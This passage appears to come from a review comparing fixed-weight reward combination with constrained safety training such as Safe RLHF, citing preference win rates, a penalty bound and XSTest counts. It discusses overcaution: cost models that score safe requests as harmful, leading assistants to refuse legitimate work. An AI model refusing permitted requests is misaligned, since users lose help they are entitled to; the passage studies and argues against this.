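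The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks. A combined score that includes safety still needs something to measure safety, and its weights take trial and error to set. Constrained training can also be fairly simple. Pandit and colleagues keep $\lambda$ fixed and apply it only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\max\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\ 0\right).$$

They prove that if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, setting $\lambda$ to at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost of the best solution within $\epsilon$ of the limit. People preferred their assistant to Safe RLHF's in 59 percent of comparisons for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Much of this advantage may come from the new cost model.

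The argument about openness is stronger. Whenever $\lambda$ stops changing, Safe RLHF is also maximising a weighted sum, and a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked as well. In practice, Safe RLHF lets the developer choose a limit on harm instead of a weight, and "at most one harmful response in 10,000" is easier to debate and check than a weight of 0.3. A fixed weight can also permit more harm when the approval data change, whereas an adjustable one responds to the measured harm.

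Needless refusals are the strongest reason for caution about strict limits. XSTest is a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. Human judges counted 221 correct answers to its safe requests from the Safe RLHF assistant, but the count was only 18 when based on the assistant's cost model. A strict limit based on that model would have excluded nearly everything useful. WildReward's refusal correction had a similar but milder drawback.

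Still, a combined score would use the same faulty cost model and only let usefulness outweigh some of its errors. The replacement cost model credited 225 correct answers, close to the human figure, so better labels can remove much of the problem without letting approval offset harm. Developers should also set a limit on overrefusals in their release tests, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass most tests for harmful content.

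Weights suit faults that users can see and easily fix, such as a long answer or a clumsy joke. Faults that users can't see or can't easily fix, such as an answer that doubles a dose of medicine, call for a limit.
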